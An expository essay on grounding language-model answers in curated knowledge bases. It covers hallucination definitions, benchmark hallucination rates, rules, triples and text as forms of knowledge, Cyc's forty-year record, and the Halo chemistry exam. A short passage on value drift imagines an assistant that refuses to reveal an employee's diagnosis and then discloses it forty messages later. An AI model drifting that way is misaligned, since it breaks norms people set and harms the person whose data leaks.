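# Hand-Built Commonsense Knowledge Bases and the Grounding of Language Model Outputs

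## What it means to ground a model's output

A knowledge base is a stored collection of facts and rules that a program can search or reason with. People have been writing commonsense knowledge bases by hand since 1984, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, an attempt to record what any adult takes for granted. ConceptNet, a later and looser network of everyday facts, got much of its content from volunteers on the web. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have since learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text, but they also produce false statements that read just like accurate ones.

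A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The usual remedy is grounding, which means tying the model's output to an outside source that people can inspect, either before or after the model writes. The source may be a collection of documents or a set of curated symbolic commitments, which are explicit facts, rules or norms that people have written or approved and that a system is meant to respect. Cyc and similar knowledge bases consist almost entirely of such commitments, so their history bears on how well grounding can work.

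### How a model writes a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute these probabilities, to make the model assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a vast body of text. Further training rewards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights, with no documents or facts supplied.

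A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, without looking anything up. This works as well as it does because true continuations are often the likely ones. But where the training text was thin, the model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the most likely continuation still reads like an answer. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, describes models as optimized for text that is coherent and suits its context, rather than for accuracy. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and they generate that reasoning the same way.

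*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami, "for his masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". The winner was Jon Fosse, but almost everything else in the answer is right. Murakami is a novelist who explores those themes, and the wording resembles a real prize announcement.

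### False, or only unsupported

The Nobel answer is false about the world. An answer can also be wrong relative to a source, and it can have either error without the other. Suppose, as Liu and colleagues do, that a model receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization would probably count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies open-ended question answering would not. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a starker example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct.

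Researchers call agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the supplied source faithfulness. Hallucination originally meant a failure of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarization, where it covered anything the document did not support, even if true. It later came to mean falsehood in general, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cites a proposal to reserve the term for departures from the evidence a model was supposed to use, and to treat factuality separately because it needs an outside authority. Researchers also label hallucinations intrinsic or extrinsic, but "extrinsic" has become nearly useless because some papers use it for claims that the source cannot confirm and others for claims with no basis in the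 training data.

Liu and colleagues try to clarify this by asking every evaluation to specify what it takes as the truth (a "reference world model"), how much of that the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then y contains a hallucination if at least one claim in C(y) is false under the chosen reference and conflict policy. Claims marked unknown do not count. In another of their examples, a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital, but the model gives it a capital and a population of two million. They mark the capital false and the population unknown. But the population figure is no better than the capital for someone who wants facts, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition that also counts unsupported statements.

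The conflict policy matters a great deal once a builder connects a model to curated knowledge. If the knowledge base always overrides the model, a perfectly faithful system will repeat every error in the knowledge base. Grounding can make a model's output faithful to its source, but the output will be factual only as far as the source is right.

### How often models guess

The clearest figures on ungrounded models come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from law to software, gives the model no documents and no tools. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. So the test measures parametric knowledge and, separately, restraint. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines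 the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

The rates vary widely between leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest rates of any model, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was this high even though it answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

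The published scores imply that, out of 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, and declines most of the rest. Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. Opus 5.5 gets roughly 65 right and 17 wrong, so it gives more correct answers than Carbon but is wrong nearly four times as often. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The benchmark's headline score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the top score has risen fast. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8, and Jackson and colleagues noted that a model declining every question would have come fourth out of 36. Carbon now scores 54, on a revised set from which Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that models had mastered. Models still guess partly because developers have trained them to, since most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

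A hallucination rate means very little without a definition of what counts as a hallucination. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for the same model. The gap between OpenAI's figures and this one is so large that the two tests almost certainly count different things.

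### One fact in three forms

Grounding needs something to ground in, and the form of the stored knowledge decides what a program can do with it. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, offers a good specimen of common sense: cut a lump of peanut butter in half and each half is a lump of peanut butter, but cut a table in half and neither half is a table. As logical rules, this might read:

```
∀K ∀x ∀y   Stuff(K) ∧ isa(x, K) ∧ halfOf(y, x)  →  isa(y, K)
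∀x ∀y      isa(x, Table) ∧ halfOf(y, x)  →  ¬isa(y, Table)
Stuff(PeanutButter)
```

The first line means that for any kind of stuff K, half of some K is also K. The second means that half of a table is never a table, and the third that peanut butter is a kind of stuff. An inference engine, a program that derives new statements from stored facts and rules, can match a lump of peanut butter to x and its half to y and conclude that the half is also peanut butter. It can then apply the rule again to conclude the same about a quarter. Adding the line Stuff(Honey) extends the rule to honey. Stuff and halfOf belong to the ontology, the scheme of categories and relations in which a knowledge base is written, and a person had to decide that Stuff was a category worth including.

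A triple stores a fact as subject, relation and object:

```
(peanut butter, is a, substance)
(table, is a, piece of furniture)
(table, has part, leg)
```

A knowledge graph is a knowledge base made of triples and viewed as a network, in which "table" is a single point where many triples meet. Triples are easy to write, collect from volunteers and search. But a triple on its own has no variables and no "if". One can store (half a table, is not a, table), but "half a table" is then just another label, and nothing follows about half a chair. Lenat ran into this early with Cyc, whose first notation filled in named slots for each concept, much like triples. It was awkward for expressing "every", relations among three things (Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio) and statements about other statements. Designers can add rules on top of a graph, but the inferences then come from the rules.

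As text, the fact could run: *Half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, because any bit of it is like any other. Half a table is not a table, because a table needs its top and legs together to stand.*

| Question | Rules | Triples | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is half of this lump peanut butter? | Yes, by derivation | Only if someone stored that very fact | Yes, for a reader |
| Is a quarter of it? | Yes, by applying the rule twice | No | A reader has to infer it |
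| What parts does a table have? | No | A leg, by lookup | A top and legs |
| Is half a pot of honey honey? | Yes, once honey is listed as stuff | No | By analogy |
| Why is half a table not a table? | No | No | Yes |

The text column is the only one that depends on a reader who understands English, though it looks the strongest. That reader is now usually a language model, whose inferences are not guaranteed to be correct. A conclusion derived from the rules is guaranteed to be true if the rules are, but these rules hold only within limits. If the lump is halved often enough, the first rule leads to the false conclusion that a single molecule is peanut butter. This kind of sharp failure, on cases slightly outside those a system was built or trained for, is called brittleness. Lenat's answer was to treat such assertions as true by default and only within a context, which Cyc calls a microtheory.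 A chemist's microtheory could leave out the halving rule.

Lenat observed that facts like these hardly ever appear in print, even in children's books, because stating them to another person would be confusing or insulting. A document search therefore often has no passage to find. Lenat's article did print this example, so a model that gets it right today may be drawing on that article. Builders of knowledge bases describe the problem as one of coverage, meaning the share of questions asked for which a knowledge base holds the necessary information.

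### Where curated knowledge can enter

For the Murakami answer, a builder with an accurate list of Nobel laureates could add the list to the training data, put it in the prompt, or check the finished answer against it.

To use the list in training, the builder turns its entries into sentences and trains the model on them until "Jon Fosse" becomes the more likely continuation. This may well work, but the knowledge is then parametric. Nobody can point to where the weights hold it or correct it by editing a line, so by the definition above it no longer grounds anything, however carefully people curated the list.

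Grounding through the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a collection for material relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. In graph retrieval, a form of RAG, the material is triples or paths from a knowledge graph. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026), in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, point out that the model may still contradict the retrieved facts while rewriting them into an answer, and that the collection may lack what the question needs. They illustrate the second problem with a question about common uses of a microwave oven. A model on its own says that microwaves reheat food, cook simple meals and charge electronic devices. With retrieval from a sparse graph, it says only that they reheat food, which removes the false claim about charging devices but also loses the true and useful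 one about cooking simple meals.

In the third arrangement, the model writes an answer, and a second program splits it into claims and compares each one with the stored facts. The claim that Murakami won in 2023 contradicts the list of laureates, so the program can flag or replace it. The list has no entry for the claim about his themes, so the builder must decide how the program handles unmatched claims. Deleting them all would remove many true statements, but keeping them all would make the check nearly worthless wherever coverage is poor. If the check uses logic rather than lookup, a model must also translate the claims from ordinary language into a formal one, a step called autoformalization. If the model mistranslates a claim, the checker tests the wrong statement, however rigorous its logic.

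Checking a system's output after it is produced is an old idea. Lenat proposed in 1995 that Cyc could perform "a final sanity check" on the output of speech recognizers and catch typing errors that spelling checkers miss. In his example, Huck rests his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock", where the writer meant "dock". Word statistics favour "sock" because it often occurs with "toes", but knowing what socks are made of makes it possible to detect the error.

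### Why values are a separate question

People write down norms as well as facts for a system to respect. "Do not tell an employer about an employee's diagnosis" can be stored in a knowledge base alongside the halving rule, in the same notation, and an inference engine can apply both in the same way. The worry about norms like this one is value drift, a change in the values a model expresses or acts on, across training, a long conversation or a long task. An assistant that refuses to pass on a diagnosis at the start of a conversation and passes it on forty messages later has drifted, even if the diagnosis is accurate. A model might also get facts about Nobel laureates wrong for years without any change in its values.

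Factual errors and drift also require different evidence. A single answer and a reference are enough to establish a factual error. Establishing drift takes at least two observations, either of the same model at different times or of successive versions, and a judgement about which changes are unwelcome, since developers also change a model's values on purpose. The references differ too. The halving rule is true because of how peanut butter behaves, whatever Lenat wrote about it, whereas the rule about diagnoses gets its authority from the people who adopted it, and a program cannot check it against the world. A knowledge base that halves the number of false statements a model makes might do nothing to keep its conduct steady, and testing whether it does requires experiments on conduct.

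## Cyc: how it was built and what forty years of records show

Lenat started Cyc to fix the brittleness of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to one narrow kind of problem. These programs could do impressive work within their specialties, but they usually did not indicate when a case lay outside them. Lenat published this analysis with Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd in 1985, a year after work on Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that grew out of American worries about Japanese computing. Lenat spun the project off as a company, Cycorp, in 1995 and worked on it until his death in 2023.

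Cycorp published little, so most of what outsiders know about Cyc's later years comes from Lenat's talks, some press reports, and Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archived web pages and old forums. Liu thinks the project failed and is openly polemical about it, but the essay quotes its sources at length, and its most damaging numbers are Lenat's own forecasts.

### What expert systems were missing

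The 1985 article takes a rule that a doctor might give to a diagnostic program. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. People find this sensible because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only the symbols, and for its purposes the rule might as well be

```
IF F083(A, B, C) = D  THEN  F002(B, C)
```

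The rule fails when a patient has a reason to lie, for instance about drug use or insanity in the family. The builder then has to add an exception and list by hand the things people lie about. The list will be incomplete, and it will need revising as new diseases appear and old stigmas fade.

Lenat and his colleagues wanted Cyc to work out such exceptions from general knowledge, in roughly these steps:

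1. Cyc asks the expert what "asked in interview" means, and the expert points to a concept it already has, Querying.
2. Cyc collects what it holds about the more general activities involved, such as communicating and remembering.
3. Some of these come with constraints. Communication requires that the listener understand and that the speaker want to convey the message. Remembering has to be accurate.
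4. Nobody has recorded how an interview can fail, but the definition of "ways it fails" tells Cyc to take each constraint and negate it.
5. This yields six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, remembered wrongly or not wanted to tell the truth, and so on.

One of the six is that the doctor did not want to ask. Cyc could discount this because doctors serve patients. The example is good because the person who entered the facts about communication need not have thought about medicine. But Cyc's designers supplied the example themselves, and the relevant facts were already in place, so it is little evidence of how often such a chain of reasoning would succeed on a rule nobody had prepared for.

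Rule bases missed exceptions, and they also took work to maintain. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system named XCON to configure customers' orders. Digital let customers choose among so many components that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still worked well, and by one estimate it saved Digital $40 million a year. But it had become so hard to change that Digital developed a new rule language and began writing XCON's successor in it.

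Rules about a product range go out of date when the products change. Cyc was built on the expectation that its knowledge would stay true, as in Lenat's example "You have to be awake to eat", so XCON's experience is not direct evidence against it. That experience is a better warning for someone who grounds a language model in prices, staff lists or software versions and budgets for entering the information but not for updating it.

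### The plan to enter it by hand

The 1985 article argues that people who meet something unexpected fall back on increasingly general knowledge. When that runs out, they try an analogy. For example, a doctor might think of containing an infection the way an army contains an enemy. A program could do the same only if it already held a great deal of general and specific knowledge. Lenat had come to this view partly because EURISKO, his earlier discovery program, repeatedly stopped producing new ideas.

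Lenat thought people would have to enter the first large stock of knowledge themselves before the program could take over, and he liked to compare this first step to priming a pump. He believed that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knew almost nothing would learn almost nothing. Reading also requires prior knowledge. Lenat later gave the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". A reader has to know a little about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are in each case.

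The team began with a one-volume desk encyclopedia, and the first article they looked at was on coke, the fuel. The article describes coke as hard, which they decided meant hard compared with other solid fuels, since coke is not hard compared with a diamond. They then wrote down the article's unstated assumptions: fuels store energy that can be released later, nobody runs an industrial process unless its products are worth more than what goes into it, and if you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke. The last rule appeared again ten years later with peanut butter as the example.

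Other texts required more layers of background knowledge. To connect "Napoleon died on St. Helena" with "Wellington was saddened", the Cyc team needed facts about how news of famous people travels. To explain why anyone passes the news on, they needed facts about curiosity and self-importance, and eventually they drew a tree of human goals. In principle this process never ends, because every piece of common sense rests on others, but the team reported that in practice it ended fairly soon, at simple facts about motivation, economics and everyday physics.

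Under the schedule, a small group of researchers would encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. From 1988 to 1993, a larger data-entry staff of 10 to 50 people would add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing existing entries. To enter Britannia metal, for example, they would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed. At a paragraph per person per day, the data entry would take about 150 person-years. That estimate leaves out the slower work the researchers had to do first.

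The plan depended on the work getting easier. In the autumn of 1985, each new article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. They also said that if the rate did not fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense. The forecast was never properly tested, because by 1990 the team had decided to encode mainly what encyclopedias leave unsaid rather than the articles themselves.

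### How Cyc stores a fact and draws a conclusion

Around the same time the team rewrote much of the system in CycL, a language based on formal logic. An assertion in CycL consists of a relation followed by the things it relates. Names of concepts and relations start with #$, and variables start with a question mark. Two assertions adapted from an example of Liu's look like this:

```
(#$isa #$Manitoba #$CanadianProvince)

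(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$CanadianProvince)
           (#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?X))
```

The first records that Manitoba is a Canadian province. The second is a rule, by which anything that is a Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada. Suppose a user asks for the subdivisions of Canada:

```
(#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?WHAT)
```

No stored assertion answers this query directly, but the query has the same form as the rule's conclusion. An inference engine can therefore match ?WHAT to ?X and look for something that meets the rule's condition of being a Canadian province. It finds Manitoba and returns it as an answer, along with the two assertions it used, so the user can see why. If the answer is wrong, one of those two assertions is wrong, and a person can fix it.

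To determine whether every province is a subdivision of Canada, Cyc sets up a temporary context containing one invented province and assumes only that it is a province. If Cyc can derive that this province is a subdivision of Canada, the same must hold for all provinces.

Most commonsense rules have exceptions, so CycL gives each assertion one of five truth values: strictly true (Cyc's term is "monotonically true"), true by default, undefined, false by default or strictly false. For example, "birds can fly" is true by default. If Cyc contains only the fact that Pingu is a bird, it can conclude that Pingu flies. If someone adds that Pingu is a penguin, Cyc has arguments for both conclusions and follows the more specific one, that penguins don't fly. If both rules were strictly true, the two conclusions would contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

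Cyc originally attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was. Lenat explained in 1995 why the team gave this up. Nobody knows exactly how likely it is that you can see a person's nose, only that it is very likely. And since any two numbers can be compared, people had started adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team instead stated outright, where it mattered, that one assertion was less likely than another. These problems also matter for anyone considering confidence scores for a knowledge graph.

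Cyc uses contexts, called microtheories, to handle a different kind of conflict. "You can usually see people's noses" is false in total darkness, so Cyc has a separate microtheory for darkness, in which you cannot see anything. A microtheory can also hold a group's beliefs. In Liu's illustration, a Christian microtheory contains the claim that Jesus is the son of God, and an Islamic one contains the claim that God has no son. Both inherit the claim that Abraham was a prophet from a shared Abrahamic microtheory. A knowledge base of this size could hardly be consistent throughout, if only because people's beliefs are inconsistent, and Cyc requires consistency only within each context.

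The drawback is that someone has to choose the context. By 2010 there were over 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, whom Liu quotes, studied the research edition of Cyc that year and found that choosing the right microtheory could easily take a trained specialist several minutes. The hierarchy was of little help. For example, the microtheory for clothing sat directly under the most general one and also several steps below it, through the microtheory for artefacts. A program that checks a language model's claims against such a knowledge base must also choose a context for every claim, and if it picks the wrong one, it may reject a true statement or pass a false one.

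### Two levels and a thousand engines

A language expressive enough for common sense is slow to reason in, so Cyc has two levels. People write assertions in CycL at what Lenat called the epistemological level. A translator then converts each assertion into one or more forms at the heuristic level, each suited to a particular reasoning engine.

A general theorem prover can work out whether a certain spruce is an animal by chaining together rules, such as Cyc's rule that nothing is both a plant and an animal, but it will also try many rules that lead nowhere. An engine written only for mutually exclusive categories can go straight from spruce to plant, find the exclusion, and answer no. Cyc had two such specialised representations in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, each with its own engine. The engines share a workspace called a blackboard. When one makes progress, it posts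 the result there, and the others work on the simpler problem that remains. A few further modules select which engines to try. The most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010.

The staff built many of these engines because Cyc had run out of time on some problem. They would ask a human expert how to solve it quickly, then build the expert's shortcut into the system. So much of the hand-written knowledge in Cyc is about how to reason and is not included in a count of assertions.

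Lenat acknowledged that Cyc gave up completeness for speed and expressiveness. Some conclusions follow from its knowledge base, but none of its inference engines will find them. If Cyc fails to derive a claim, the claim may be false, the knowledge base may lack a fact, or the engines may have failed to find the derivation. Someone using such a system to check a model's answers should respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the system's output which one has occurred.

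Even when Cyc completes a derivation, the conclusion can be absurd. Clive Thompson reported in 2001 that Cyc had concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. Expert systems were brittle in the same way, but Cyc's assertions are more general, so a single missing one can lead to wrong conclusions about any number of objects.

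### Forecasts and outcomes

To his credit, Lenat made predictions with dates and numbers, which makes the project unusually easy to evaluate. The first forecast below comes from the 1985 article, and the rest come from Liu's collection.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 150 person-years of data entry to encode a desk encyclopedia | The team changed its plan by 1990 |
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Few people outside Cycorp ever used it |
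| 1990 | Self-sustaining learning by 1995 | In 1995 Lenat put his hopes in the next ten years |
| 1991 | Reading to become easier than hand entry at about 10 million facts | Cyc had 15 million by 2015 and did not learn by reading on its own |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |
| 2001 | Everything humanity knows by 2011 | Did not happen |

Liu puts the total effort at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The 2,000 is not directly comparable with the 1985 figure of 150, because the two figures are for different jobs and the earlier one left out the researchers.

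A missed date alone is weak evidence about the idea behind a project, because software forecasts are often late. The 1991 forecast is more informative because it specified how much knowledge Cyc would need before it started reading for itself. Cyc reached that amount and did not start. But the estimated threshold kept changing. In 1995 Lenat described a million hand-written axioms as the critical mass he had aimed for, and Cyc had about a million by then. Around 1990 he and his colleague R. Guha had estimated that a million assertions made up 0.1% of common sense and that Cyc would need 10% to 50%, or at least 100 million assertions. By 2015 he considered Cyc 95% of the way to the threshold with 15 million. Nobody could measure how much common sense there is, so a defender could always say that the threshold was a little higher.

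Translation from English into CycL never worked well enough. Translating from CycL into English is fairly easy, and by the early 2000s Cyc could produce correct but wooden English. To read English, it used quick keyword matching first, then templates (one treated someone "involved in kidnapping" someone else as the perpetrator), and finally a full grammatical analysis. A person usually had to check the result. Lenat had expected common sense to make reading easy. The early lists of facts may have been too small for that, or perhaps common sense in the form of logical assertions doesn't help much with reading.

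The record is not enough to determine which of these it was. Cyc was a single project with one leader and one basic design, and outsiders could not try a different reader on the full knowledge base. The team also spent some of its time on work outside the original goal. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved it in the direction it needed to go. The history is strong evidence against the specific prediction that a few million hand-written assertions would let a program take over its own learning. It is much weaker evidence against hand-written knowledge that nobody expects to grow by itself, which is what most builders now want when they ground a model.

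### What an assertion costs

Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. I would not lean on either figure.

At $200 million for 30 million assertions, each one cost nearly $7, more than the estimate for either period. By 2002 the project had spent about $60 million and held some 1.5 million assertions, or about $40 each.

Some assertions take much longer to enter than others. Around 1990 the Cyc team estimated that encoding one rule took 80 minutes, including the time to elicit it from someone and test it. For a terrorism database that Cycorp ran from 2004 to 2008, a lightly trained analyst filling in forms could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, such as that a certain group began in 1990. At that rate each assertion took 36 seconds, less than a hundredth of the time for a rule. The average over the whole project is about eight minutes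 per assertion, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

The later fall in cost may mean that Cyc's existing knowledge had started to make new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat hoped, or only that Cycorp was entering easier material for paying customers. Liu leans towards the second explanation, which seems more likely because business rules that a customer has already written down are much easier to formalize than intuitions about statues. Anyone budgeting for a curated knowledge base should probably ask first how much of it will come from rules that are already written down.

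Lenat himself called the number of assertions a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. One general assertion that occupations rarely overlap, plus a thousand lines such as "surgeons are doctors", made it unnecessary to write another million lines saying that surgeons are rarely masons and doctors rarely plumbers. An article in Cognitive World makes the same argument when comparing Cyc's 15 million items with the 70 billion facts that Google advertised for its search engine. Most of Cyc's items were general, like "If you own something, you own all its parts". The argument is fair, and it means that Cyc's size understates what one could derive from it. It also means that the growth from one million to 30 million is poor evidence of progress.

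### Open editions and paying customers

In June 2001, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the public would get to see Cyc that summer, after 17 years of work (Hiltzik, 2001). Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free edition containing a small part of the knowledge base, and hoped that volunteers on the internet would add millions of assertions. A fuller edition, ResearchCyc, was available only for research and ended around 2019. Cycorp issued its last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking the fragment for Cyc itself. Most of the public documentation also disappeared between 2014 and 2016, about when the company turned to commercial work.

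Liu looked for substantial applications of either edition and found none. Academics found Cyc hard to use, and they had little reason to build on something whose most valuable parts they could not see. People who had linked their data to OpenCyc had no say when its owner withdrew it, and builders today take the same risk if they ground a system's answers in a knowledge base that someone else owns.

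The commercial record is better, though thinly documented. Customers included the drug company Glaxo, which used Cyc to manage a thesaurus of pharmaceutical terms, and Goldman Sachs, which used it to monitor its own computer systems. The American government provided roughly half the money until about 2010, much of it for intelligence work. During that work, Cyc reportedly suggested that terrorists might send anthrax through the post, six months before someone did. It also suggested that they might attack the Hoover Dam with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives, apparently because nothing in its knowledge base ruled out dolphins in a desert reservoir.

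The Cleveland Clinic provides the most detailed case. Doctors there wanted to find patients for clinical studies without writing database queries. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". A pericardial window is a heart operation. Cyc translated the request into several fragments of formal query, and the doctor picked the ones that matched what they meant. Cyc then assembled the full query, ran it, and returned the patients with a chain of reasons for each. Having the doctor confirm the translation was a sensible way to work around Cyc's weakness in English, and designers who now use language models for the same translation could well do the same.

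Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. If true, this is the strongest evidence for the original idea, because general knowledge entered for no particular purpose proved useful in cardiology. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked his claim. A separate report from 2012 describes Cyc as one component of a larger system at the clinic, which kept its patient data as 120 million triples.

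### What defenders can claim

According to Lenat, the team met about 150 technical obstacles and had cleared them all by 1990. Some of the solutions, such as contexts and default truth, have held up well. At a conference in Tokyo in 1986, Lenat's team saw a Japanese project's ontology that first divided things into those with souls and those without. Only large trees counted as having souls, so the Japanese team had to state twice that trees need water. Lenat concluded that a strange ontology does little harm beyond making the knowledge base longer, and that his own team had wasted time trying to get the most general categories exactly right.

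In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) "wholeheartedly" agreed with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world built in. Language models have borne this out. But Lenat believed that people would have to enter that knowledge by hand, and in 1995 he wrote that statistics could not determine who "they" refers to in the sentence about the police. Models trained on the statistics of text now do this routinely, without anyone entering the knowledge by hand.

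The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for symbolic methods, but in 2015 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organizations had tested it privately without releasing the results. Apart from Project Halo's chemistry questions, outsiders had little evidence by which to judge it. Marcus remained interested in Cyc, and in 2023 he and Lenat proposed combining it with language models.

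Cycorp outlived most of the AI companies of the 1980s. Lenat said in 2022 that it had never taken on debt and could support itself on private customers alone, and Liu still described its finances as healthy in 2025. But Liu found no sign that its commonsense knowledge gave it an advantage over IBM or Oracle, which sell similar services for combining and searching a company's data.

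## Examinations set for hand-built knowledge systems

The builder of a knowledge system can demonstrate it with questions it can answer, so a real examination needs questions from someone else. Very few hand-built systems have ever been given one. In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project to test the program with everyday questions of his own. The visit was informal, with no agreed scoring method and no second system for comparison, so it is anecdotal evidence at best. Better evidence comes from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which tested knowledge systems in the late 1990s, and the strongest comes from a chemistry exam a few years later.

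### Seventy pages of chemistry

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's science and could tutor students in it. Before trying to build one, his company Vulcan ran a six-month trial, the Halo Pilot, to see what existing technology could do. Vulcan privately meant to make the trial hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

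Cycorp and the German software company Ontoprise each entered a team, and the research institute SRI International led a third, with members from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Each team received the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook and 50 sample questions, and had four months to encode the material in logic. The pages cover quantities in reactions, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium, and contain nearly 100 laws. Vulcan decided against physics because physics questions often depend on diagrams. It also wanted a subject that did not require reasoning about uncertain facts.

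After the four months, Vulcan locked the systems on its own servers and only then released the exam. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* reports that a chemistry professor wrote it in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which American high-school students take to earn college credit. The exam had 100 questions, half of them multiple choice and most of the rest in several parts, worth 168 marks in total. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions by hand into their systems' formal languages. Three chemistry professors then marked every answer once for correctness and once for the explanation, which the system had to give in English.

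Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, describe SRI's system and give the average marks for all three.

| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole exam | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Explanations, whole exam | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Correctness, multiple choice | 70% | About 70% | Slightly above 50% |
| Running time in the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
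| Running time after repairs | About half an hour | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

SRI's 49% would earn a 3 on the five-point scale of a full AP exam, where the average student gets 2.82. SRI's score was better than Vulcan had expected, and a 3 is enough for course credit at some leading universities. But the comparison with students is loose. As Barker and colleagues point out, the systems' exam covered only part of the AP syllabus, used imitations of real AP questions, and did not deduct marks for wrong answers.

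### A hundred times more knowledge

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others. It combined the 6,000 concepts of OpenCyc, the free edition, with 8,000 more from the full Cyc and 1,000 new ones for chemistry. Ontoprise started from scratch and wrote 41 concepts, 47 relations and 345 axioms. Cycorp could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge, but the size of its knowledge base explains some of the difference in running time.

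Cycorp lost some marks because of how its system answered multiple-choice questions, which had little to do with chemistry. The system first tried to prove one of the five choices. If that failed, it tried to disprove the others, and it sometimes ended up with more than one answer, which earned nothing. The other teams had hard-coded whether to look for a proof or eliminate wrong answers. Cycorp had a slight edge on the longer, mostly quantitative questions, where its system could not lose marks this way.

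SRI probably led largely because its four chemists condensed the 70 pages into 35 pages of terms and laws before anyone encoded them. The other two teams relied on knowledge engineers, who had to learn the chemistry as they went, and both said they would use chemists next time. Ontoprise is therefore the fairer comparison for Cycorp, since it also had no chemists and also began with the textbook rather than the sample questions. Ontoprise still scored higher than Cycorp with a tiny fraction of Cycorp's knowledge.

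The result is evidence against the common hope that a large stock of background knowledge will improve a specialised system as soon as someone adds it. It does not show that general knowledge is useless in chemistry, because Cycorp's engineers had only four months to connect the new material to what Cyc already held, and they used only part of Cyc.

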